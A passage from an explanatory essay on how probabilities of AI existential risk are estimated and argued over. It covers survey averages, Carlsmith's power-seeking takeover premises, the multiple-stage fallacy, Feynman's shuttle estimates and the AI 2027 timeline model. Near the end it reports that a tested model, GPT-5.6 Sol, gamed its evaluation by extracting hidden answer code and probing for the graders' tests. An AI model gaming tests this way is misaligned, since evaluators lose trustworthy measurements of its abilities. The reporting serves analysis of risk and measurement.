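Some participants had simpler explanations for the lack of agreement. In the comments on the Institute's announcement, one said that feedback from team members often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wanted to set up calls, because a slow comment thread seemed a poor place to change anyone's mind about such a complicated subject. This kind of discussion didn't produce agreement, but a better kind might have.

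Checking short-run accuracy hasn't settled the dispute either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction, but that skill is knowledge of the other participants, which may or may not come with knowledge of AI.

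### Mean, median and publication

When experts' answers differ by large factors, the choice of average can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose five experts give 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The median is 1%. The mean is 11.2%, and nearly all of it comes from the highest answer. If that answer rises to 90%, the mean rises to 19.2% and the median stays at 1%. If the lowest answer instead falls by a factor of 10,000, from 0.001% to 0.0000001%, neither the mean nor the median visibly changes. The geometric mean (multiply the five answers and take the fifth root) would fall from about 0.5% to 0.08%.

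The median fairly describes a typical respondent. The mean makes sense for a reader who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, because a one-in-five chance that the true risk is 50% adds ten percentage points to the overall risk. At the February summit, nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more, which helps to explain why the mean was 34% and the median 25%. A campaigner could accurately quote the higher figure and a sceptic the lower one.

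The same problem arises with a single forecaster. Suppose she is 90% confident that the risk is 0.1% but gives a 10% chance to a worldview in which it is 20%. Her mean estimate is about 2.1% and her median is 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasting scoring rules reward her for reporting the mean, though the median may be closer to what we would call her real belief. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of about twenty.

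Published results usually leave out the spread of individual guesses, and adding a confidence interval doesn't necessarily restore it. In the tournament's results for extinction from all causes, the top of the superforecasters' 95% interval was about twice the bottom. That interval describes where the median of a similar group would probably fall, so it doesn't show that the superforecasters knew the risk to within a factor of two. Asking four times as many people would roughly halve its width, even if none of them knew anything new.

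A published median can also influence the next survey. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that forecasters paid to predict one another will start from the 2022 medians and adjust them slightly. Their answers would then cluster, which would look like growing agreement.

### The case against using these numbers in policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the 2024 essay that makes these criticisms, argues that no version of the procedure can justify an extinction probability for public policy. Someone who publishes odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, but a government that stops companies from releasing their models openly restricts people who may reasonably disagree, so it owes them an explanation. It can't just cite a forecaster's 10% estimate unless the forecaster can explain the number. Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to do that.

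Inductive estimates rely on past cases, as insurers' estimates do. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave superforecasters their name, argues that this approach can work even for events that seem unique. Greece would have been the first country to leave the euro, but analysts could compare its exit with failed negotiations or with countries withdrawing from treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is much less like any past event than a Greek exit would have been.

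The deductive way to get a probability is to calculate it from a theory. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes says the chance of catching a thief that night is exactly two-thirds. He can calculate this because he has worked out that a jewel is hidden in one of six busts and that the thief is searching them one by one. AI forecasters have no comparable theory. Some have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it would need as much as the brain and then assuming a figure for the brain. Even if both assumptions were correct, they would not show whether people would lose control of such a system.

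The subjective way to get a probability is to rely on the forecaster's judgment. A forecaster who can't give reasons can only point to a record of past success, and the essay argues that such a record is almost useless for small risks. In its example, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports anything below 1% as 1%, even a one-in-a-million risk. Under the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, a judge would have to score about a hundred million forecasts before F was 95% likely to be ahead. Under the Brier score, which averages squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

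This calculation requires more events than necessary because F and G forecast different events, so luck outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 events would be enough. If the judge used only events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. A judge can therefore detect people who exaggerate small risks in fields that have many of them, such as industrial accidents. There aren't a thousand comparable cases for extinction, so the essay's conclusion still holds where it matters most.

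The essay also lists reasons to expect overestimates. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and in parts of the AI safety community a high p(doom) may signal commitment. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they set this aside because the people asking for restrictions rely on high estimates.

They reissued the essay more than two years later because they thought p(doom) was influencing politics more than ever. In a new preface, they say they aren't accusing forecasters of intending to mislead and don't expect AI safety advocates to stop using probabilities. They think putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. In the essay, they also support forecasting AI milestones, such as effects on jobs, and don't argue that governments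 should do nothing.

### Replies

The Metaculus product manager who answered the essay argues for using numbers even when they are guesses. She imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who gives such an attack a 1% chance, would go up to 1 in 1,000. The worrier, who gives it an 80% chance, would go up only to 10.2%. From these numbers, a reader can see that the two disagree about the near future as well as about extinction.

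The sceptic's numbers in the example are also inconsistent, which she doesn't mention. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to 1 in 1,000 means that the risk today must be at least 1 in 100,000, ten times what the sceptic says. If he had written "negligible" and "somewhat more worried", nobody could have caught the mistake. Even inaccurate probabilities have the advantage of making such mistakes easier to catch.

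She also defends the way estimates change when someone repeats the exercise. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying there would be no invasion. The invasion began on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute. It doesn't carry over to extinction, because nobody will be able to check the final number.

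Grace replies in the same FAQ that a government is guessing whether a technology's benefits outweigh its harms whether it hurries the technology along or regulates it. Where no trustworthy model exists, she argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is in charge. But she sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and she would rather people respond with urgent and more careful analysis than act on the exact figures.

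The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no validated method produced 3% or 25%, and nobody in the exchange claims otherwise. Their argument that, if we trust anyone's estimate, we should trust the forecasting specialists over the AI experts is weaker, because the two groups have since done equally well on the questions that can be checked. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is a judgment about the same unprecedented event, and they give no more of a track record for it than the people they criticise.

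Grace is right that doing nothing also rests on a guess, but the guess doesn't have to be a percentage, and a survey may not be the best place to get one. The remaining disagreement is about who has to justify their position. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want to restrict other people's freedom, and they recommend policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. A reader of their essay objected that the risk could also be high, so the policies should make sense in that case too. If a measure is worth having at both 0.38% and 3%, a government doesn't need to decide whether to believe the superforecasters or the AI experts. If it is worth having only at 3%, the government does have to decide, and the tournament results don't show which group is right.

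## What happens when guesses are multiplied

A forecaster who can't explain why a risk is 3% can split the question into steps, guess the chance of each step, and multiply. Readers can then argue with one step at a time. The multiplication follows an exact law, the chain rule for conditional probabilities. To get the chance that several things all happen, you take the chance of the first, multiply it by the chance of the second in cases where the first has happened, multiply that by the chance of the third in cases where both have happened, and so on:

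P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

When people multiply probabilities to find the chance that two events both happen, they often forget that the second probability should be the chance of the second event given the first. Suppose that on any day an office building has a 1% chance of a power cut and a 1.5% chance that its lifts stop, and that a power cut always stops the lifts. The chance that the lifts stop given a power cut is 100%, so the chance of both is 1%. Multiplying 1% by 1.5% instead gives 0.015%, which is too low by a factor of about 67.

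### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known use of the chain rule on AI is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the chance that people will permanently lose control to AI systems by 2070. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on such risks. He was worried about systems that make their own plans and seek power, such as money, computers or influence over people, because power helps with almost any goal. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, even if it doesn't kill everyone.

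He put a probability on each of six premises, assuming that the earlier ones were true. The last two columns of the table, which are not his, show the results when every value is ten percentage points lower or higher, capped at 100%.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's value | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI systems that plan and understand power become possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% |
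| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some that are in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
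| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

The multiplication is easier to follow as a count of 1,000 imagined futures. Powerful AI systems become possible in 650 of them, and companies have strong incentives to build them in 520 of those. Safe systems are much harder to build in 208 of the 520, and the systems that get built do a trillion dollars of damage in 135 of the 208. Humanity loses power in 54 of the 135, and 51 of those 54 count as catastrophes.

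Two people who put a premise at 55% and 65% would hardly notice that they disagreed. But if one puts all six premises at 55% and the other puts them all at 65%, the second person's risk estimate is about three times the first's. The estimates in the table range from 1.6% to 12.7%, a factor of nearly eight.

When Carlsmith tried low-end and high-end values for the premises, his total ran from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly" and said he gave them because a phrase like "significant risk" would communicate less. He thought he might add a percentage point or two for disasters that didn't fit his premises exactly.

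In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so a reader of the report can't tell which premises' probabilities he changed. Raising each by only ten percentage points would be enough.

### How the errors combine

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they are a convenient way to see how errors in the steps affect the total. If P is the product of several probabilities, log P is the sum of their logarithms, and the spread of a sum follows a standard formula:

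Var(log P) = the sum of every Var(log pᵢ) + 2 × the sum of Cov(log pᵢ, log pⱼ) over all pairs

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Cov is the covariance of two steps, which is positive if someone who guesses too high on one step tends to guess too high on the other, and zero if the two errors are unrelated.

Suppose a forecaster makes six guesses and is typically off by a factor of 1.5 on each. If the errors are unrelated, some cancel out and the product is typically off by a factor of about 2.7. If all six errors go in the same direction, the product is off by 1.5 to the sixth power, or a factor of 11.4. In Carlsmith's case, if a separate coin toss moved each premise up or down ten points, 40 of the 64 possible products would fall between 3% and 7%. The 1.6% and 12.7% in the table appear only if all six coins land the same way.

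Carlsmith conditioned each premise on the earlier ones, which accounts for dependence between the events but not for covariance between his errors in estimating them. A person who is too pessimistic about technology will probably be too pessimistic at several steps. Carlsmith also tried a small Monte Carlo model, which narrowed the 1% to 40% range somewhat, but he said it left out some of the correlations.

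Correlation can also change the average. Take a disaster that needs three steps, and suppose you don't know whether the probability of each step is 0.1 or 0.9 and think the two are equally likely. If learning one value tells you nothing about the others, there are eight equally likely combinations:

- all three are 0.9, and the risk is 72.9% (one combination)
- two are 0.9 and one is 0.1, and the risk is 8.1% (three combinations)
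- one is 0.9 and two are 0.1, and the risk is 0.9% (three combinations)
- all three are 0.1, and the risk is 0.1% (one combination)

The average is 12.5%, though the risk is 8.1% or less in seven of the eight combinations. If instead the three values always move together, only 72.9% and 0.1% are possible, and the average is 36.5%. So someone who clearly states that they are unsure of each step could still be wrong about the total by a factor of about three.

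### "Dissolving" AI risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a health economist's entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, used this lopsided pattern to argue that people worried about AI overestimate the risk. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AI with human-level general abilities is invented, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would make it change direction.

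The economist looked for models of AI catastrophe that spelled out their steps and found only Carlsmith's, along with ten reviews that put other numbers into it. The economist then surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using six steps adapted from Carlsmith's model that assumed the AI would be invented. The average answers were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. When respondents estimated the overall risk directly, their average was 23.2%.

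A computer then ran 5,000 simulations. In each run, it picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers. One run might combine a pessimist's view of how hard safety is with an optimist's view of whether people could regain control. About half the runs gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% of them gave a risk of 50% or more. A single low answer can pull the product close to zero, and no high answer can make up for it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged.

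The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across these runs, converted back into a probability. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% probability means odds of 0.25. An ordinary mean of the same runs must be close to 18.7%, because the computer drew each step separately and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. The simulation therefore hardly changed the average risk, and the fall to 1.6% came from using a different kind of average.

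Which average to use depends on what the spread of answers represents. Suppose two forecasters study the same evidence, and one says 1% and the other 9%. If you think each has missed the truth by a similar factor, in opposite directions, the geometric mean of about 3% is a better estimate than the ordinary mean of 5%. But if the numbers describe different ways the world might be, and you don't know which is real, the chance of disaster is the ordinary mean. In the three-step example, the geometric mean of the odds is 3.2%. Someone who used that figure to price a bet that pays £100 if the disaster happens would charge £3.20 and pay out £12.50 on average.

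The economist describes the runs as possible worlds and concludes that we more likely than not live in one where the risk is below 3%. If the runs are possible worlds, the ordinary mean is the right one for a bet, and 1.6% isn't the chance of catastrophe. The economist concedes that it is debatable whether 1.6% gives the fairest betting odds, and says the spread matters more than any single number.

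The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations, and it suits that question better than it suits AI risk. The essay quotes an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander in which God flips a coin and makes either 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. That average is a number of civilisations, and it is a poor guide to the chance that any exist. In the AI case, the quantity being averaged is already a probability, and the ordinary average of the possible probabilities is the overall probability.

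The runs also don't account for any tendency of people who give high answers at one step to give high answers at others. The economist admits that the method breaks down if the steps are correlated. They may be, since positive correlation would push the average of people's direct answers above 18.7%, and that average was 23.2%. But respondents may also have been thinking of disasters outside the six steps, which would raise the average too.

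The 1.6% also depends on how the economist treated the lowest answers. Every 0% had to be changed to 1%, since a single zero would have made the geometric mean zero. Changing the answer of one of the 42 respondents from 1% to 0.01% at one step would lower the 1.6% to about 1.4%.

The essay's practical advice is sounder than its headline. If the average combines very safe and very dangerous possibilities, finding out which is real is very useful. In the three-step example, learning that one step has a probability of 0.1 cuts the average risk from 12.5% to 2.5%, and learning that it is 0.9 raises it to 22.5%. The economist thought the most useful step to study was whether people could stop an AI that was already trying to take power.

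### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks an AI catastrophe is very likely, objected more generally to multiplying the probabilities of steps. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, the statistician Nate Silver wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination, with at best a 50% chance at each, for a combined chance of at most about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's numbers implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two.

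In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky's main explanation is that Silver probably judged the later stages using his original view of Trump, without imagining what he would believe after watching Trump win for months. He adds that even people who know they should condition on the earlier stages find it hard to change their minds enough when they are only imagining those stages. People also list stages that aren't strictly necessary, and they avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who wants an event to look unlikely can therefore add stages to lower the estimate.

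The chance of passing the later stages can rise sharply once a candidate has passed the earlier ones. Suppose there was a 5% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass each stage with 90% probability, and a 95% chance that he was a weak one, who would pass each with 40%. His chance of passing all six is then about 3%. But a weak candidate rarely passes four stages, so by that point he is more likely than not to be a strong one, and his chance of passing the last two is 53%. Both figures are correct. The *Multiple stage fallacy* article likewise allows that Silver's low advance estimate may have been reasonable, and says his mistake was in his estimates for the later stages.

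People also make the opposite mistake. Someone with a 90% chance of opening each of ten unrelated locks will open all ten only 35% of the time, but many people would guess higher. In *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, van Gelder (2016) thinks Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why people allegedly fail to multiply in such cases. In ordinary life, getting through one obstacle is usually evidence that you will get through the next.

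### Soares's objection and Carlsmith's replies

Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, applied the complaint to Carlsmith. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%. Six such steps multiply to about 1.5% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. He worried that this habit had largely produced Carlsmith's 5% estimate.

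Soares's and Carlsmith's own numbers are only weak evidence that adding steps lowers the answer. Soares's quick guesses gave 77% for a three-step version of the argument and 69% for the six-step version, and he said his real estimate was higher than either. Carlsmith's three-step version (65%, 35% and 20%) gives 4.6%, slightly lower than his six-step total. This may just reflect his effort to keep his answers consistent, and he warned that he had got used to thinking in six steps.

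Soares also objected that many routes lead to disaster and people have to avoid all of them. If there are ten unrelated routes, each with a 10% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 65%. On this view, survival requires several things to go right. In an illustration using numbers Soares said were not his own, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, one of the published reviews of the report, likewise argues that Carlsmith's framing may push estimates down.

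Carlsmith answered that the survival argument depends almost entirely on the claim that humanity needs all three conditions to survive. If humanity had a 30% chance of surviving without one or more of them, its overall chance would rise from 22.5% to about 46%. He also doubted that his premises missed many routes to AI takeover, since almost any such story involves large-scale damage and a loss of human power. He didn't think scenarios outside his premises made up close to half the total risk.

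Counting routes can mislead in the same way as counting steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that moderate guesses push up the total probability when any one of the listed events would be enough to cause the outcome. The ten routes give 65% only if they are unrelated. If all ten depend on the same flaw in how developers train AI systems, so that either all are open or none is, the chance of disaster is still 10%.

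Carlsmith thinks some claims really do consist of several parts, and an analyst has to judge how many. His example was a prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you'll be hit by lightning while a shark eats you. Nobody should treat that as one claim and give it a 50% probability. In a comment on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that leaving a claim whole can hide how many conditions must hold for it to be true.

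Soares and Carlsmith agreed more about correlation. Soares argued that if the first few stages of a surprising story come true, whatever caused them will probably cause the rest, so the later probabilities should be close to 100%. He thought an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would very likely be able to defeat humanity. Carlsmith said he had been considering changing the probability of his fifth premise for this reason. Raising it from 40% to 80% would by itself take his total from 5% to 10%.

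He saw less reason to link the other premises, because how hard it is to make AI safe has little to do with how soon it arrives. The most likely link he could find was that "Eliezer is right about stuff". If Yudkowsky's general outlook is correct, several of Carlsmith's guesses are too low at once, and this possibility creates the positive covariance in the formula. The chain rule can't settle how likely that is, so each reader has to judge it. Soares and Carlsmith can still use the rule to see that they disagree mainly about whether safety is hard and whether people could recover from early failures.

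### A small guess times eight billion people

Some calculations multiply a single guess by an enormous number. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explained why he had joined the advisory panel of Jacob Tsimerman's new institute for mathematical research on AI safety. He set out Tsimerman's case that everyone who can help should do so. On this argument, if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

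The arithmetic is right if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. About 8.3 billion people are alive, and a thousandth of that is 8.3 million. But a reader could take a 0.1% cut to mean a thousandth of the existing risk. The result would then be 830,000 lives if the risk is 10%, and 83,000 if it is 1%.

The 8.3 billion comes from censuses and is accurate to within a few percent, so almost all the error in the product comes from the 0.1%. Gowers introduced that figure with an "if" and offered no estimate of what mathematicians could achieve. If the true figure is a thousand times smaller, the expected number of lives falls to 8,300. If the research sped up dangerous AI, the number would be negative. The word "expected" is also easy to misread. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the mathematicians' work would make no difference to whether humanity survived, and in the remaining case it would save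 everyone.

The calculation still works well as a reason to take the subject seriously, because the argument doesn't need the 0.1% to be accurate. A modest effort can be worthwhile even if it has only a small chance of preventing everyone's death, just as people buy fire extinguishers they will probably never use. Gowers also says he is far too uncertain about extinction risk to persuade anyone of a particular position.

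Multiplying a guessed reduction in extinction risk by the world's 8.3 billion people is a bad way to decide how much to spend. Suppose an institute costs $100 million and a government is willing to pay $1 million to save a life. The institute then has to save 100 expected lives, which means cutting the risk of extinction by one in 83 million. Nobody can tell whether a group of mathematicians would cut the risk by that much or by a thousand times less. If it were a thousand times less, the government would be wasting 99.9% of its money. A rival institute could make the same calculation with its own guess. The 8.3 billion is the same for every project that aims to prevent extinction, so it can't help the government choose between them.

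## How analysts' choices can fit a figure to a conclusion

An analyst with reasonable inputs and correct arithmetic can still reach the figure she hoped for or expected, without lying, because she chooses what to count, which formula to use and when to stop checking. She may start from the answer and look for assumptions that produce it, look for mistakes only while the figure seems wrong, or pick a formula that gives much the same answer whatever the data.

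An analyst can easily stop checking too early without meaning to. Suppose the true risk is 6% and the analyst expects about 3%. Her spreadsheet contains two mistakes, one that doubles the result and one that halves it, so it shows 6%. She thinks this looks too high, checks her work, and corrects the mistake that doubled the result. The spreadsheet now shows 3%, so she stops. She was right to correct that mistake, but the remaining one makes her figure half what it should be.

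### The shuttle estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers at NASA and its contractors put the chance of losing a space shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He reported the estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986.

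The first figure started from a count of rocket failures. Louis Ullian, a safety officer, had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges to destroy it if it was falling towards a city. He studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Those flights included the first few of each new rocket, when designers are still finding their mistakes, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. With special care in choosing and inspecting parts, he thought the rate might fall below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. These judgments made the estimated failure rate about four times lower than the recorded one, but each had a stated reason that someone could dispute.

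NASA's officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no people. Because the shuttle carried a crew, they wrote, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials seem to have inferred how safe the shuttle was from how safe a crewed vehicle needs to be. He pointed out that at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

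In a lecture after the investigation, Feynman (1987) described asking three engineers and a manager to write down the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100 percent confident in the engines, minus a tiny amount that turned out to be 1 in 100,000.

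Engineers also disagreed with one another. According to the appendix, engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the people who started from the record of failures came much closer than management.

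NASA also relaxed its standards as evidence of trouble came in. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, though the designers had expected no erosion. On one flight the gas ate a third of the way through a ring's radius. A test ring had not failed until it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to finding a crack one-third of the way through a bridge beam and calling the bridge safe.

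Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion. Part of it was based on known physics, but its central formula came from fitting a line to data on a similar material. Some data points were twice as high as the fitted line and others half as high, so the real erosion could easily be double the prediction. Feynman thought the mistake was "believing the answer", not making such a model.

The rules for the engines' turbine blades changed in a similar way. The original rule allowed a part to run for half as long as two test samples had each run without failing. Then cracks appeared in the blades, the earliest after 1,375 seconds (adjusted to full power), and NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds. When someone objected that this left no margin, officials pointed to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, although two others that ran at least that long had 17 cracked blades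 between them. Finally, they counted a blade as failed only if it broke completely, and by that definition no engine had failed.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group also published a computer simulation of when a company would develop a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The computational physicist titotal examined the simulation's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) and called the model's basic structure highly questionable.

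The simpler of the model's two methods starts from time horizons, a measure devised by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. An 80% time horizon of 15 minutes means that a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The simulation started with a 15-minute horizon, which doubled after 4.5 months. In some runs, each later doubling also took 4.5 months, which gives exponential growth. In the others, given 45% of the weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, which the authors called superexponential growth.

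If doublings keep getting faster in this way, infinitely many of them fit into a limited time. Write T for the length of the first doubling. The total time is then

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + 0.729T + … = T / 0.1 = 10T

With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula, so that date is the same whether AI begins at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The table shows how long each kind of growth takes to reach a horizon of 1.5 working months, which one forecaster thought would be enough for a superhuman coder. These times leave out the simulation's other adjustments.

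| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 17.2 years | 3.7 years |

Someone on Reddit ran the full simulation starting from 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most common date was still the middle of 2026. The change had little effect on the fastest runs, which had produced the most striking dates.

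The 10% mattered far more. At 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 15%, after 30. The original simulation drew many of its inputs at random but kept the 10% and the 15-minute starting point fixed in every run, so the spread of results did not reflect uncertainty about either. The caption of a graph published with the scenario gave 15%.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the nanosecond test changes AI's current time horizon but wrongly leaves its current doubling time alone. The team thinks doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so if AI were at 15 nanoseconds today, its doublings would be much slower and would only speed up to 4.5 months when it reached 15 minutes. This is a fair defence of the formula, but it also means that the forecast depends almost entirely on the present doubling time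 and the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time, and the team had little evidence for the 10%. The response acknowledges that the team didn't spend much time considering other formulas before publishing.

They do have an argument for some kind of superexponential growth. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI that could reliably do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. titotal doubts that an infinite horizon makes sense, since it would mean tasks that take a person forever. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show when the faster growth begins or how fast it is.

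The data don't settle this either. titotal fitted the authors' superexponential formula and an alternative of titotal's own, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. They fitted about equally well, but the first gives an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the second gives a horizon of a few months.

The model's more complex method used RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. The authors estimated that the best human would score 1.5, assumed that AI scores would level off at 2.0, and fitted a curve. As a check, they varied the ceiling between 1.75 and 2.25 and found that the forecast hardly changed. titotal pointed out that every ceiling in that range is above 1.5, and that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data too, the curve had already almost levelled off. The authors answered that this was implausible because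 known solutions already score 1.0, twice that curve's maximum. They were probably right about the ceiling, but their check could not have exposed a wrong one. The simulation also didn't use the curve. The forecasters entered their own dates for when AI would reach 1.5, and the authors later agreed that they should have made this clear.

The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Fixing one bug in how the code calculated the speed of AI research delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections from titotal and another critic, along with a few small ones the authors made themselves, moved the median in the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029, using one forecaster's inputs. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors say that corrections of this size are normal in a young field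 and that 30% is still high enough to plan for. They have since concluded that they should have given superexponential growth more than 45% of the weight.

They also hadn't run the model backwards before publishing to see whether it reproduced past progress, which it did poorly, partly because of the bug. The superexponential version looks much better after the fix, but the authors say they were lucky. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a commentary on the dispute, welcomes titotal's work but objects that it sometimes demands too close a match with past data. With so few data points, a close match wouldn't prove much, but checking for one would have been an easy way to find the bug.

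### Three values for one model

An ordinary choice can have a large effect even when measuring an AI model that already exists. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to find its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The model often cheated, and METR detected cheating at a higher rate than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer, and in others it submitted work designed to reveal the tests METR would use to check it.

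| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, and an analyst could defend any of the three rules. A model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, so METR normally records a failure. But the model might have been able to do the work honestly, so discarding the attempt as uninformative also seems reasonable. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years. Counting cheating as success makes sense for someone who wants to know what the model can achieve by any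 means.

The choice also affects how Sol ranks against its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, by the standard rule, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. An analyst could quote 11.3 hours to make Sol seem unremarkable, or 270 hours to cause alarm.

METR published all three values and said that none was a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a sensible use of the evidence, but because the trend informed METR's judgment of Sol, that judgment can't also serve as independent evidence for the trend.

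METR had already revised its figures in March to correct a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so the mistake had also made progress look slightly faster than it was. A 20% error is small beside a 24-fold difference, but it is much harder to notice. An analyst who checked only surprising results would have missed it, because a horizon of ten hours looks no stranger than one of eight.

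Analysts also make other judgments that affect the figures before they fit a curve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the other 26. In a January note published by METR (2026), a main author of the original time-horizon paper wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

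### Figures that organisations produce about themselves

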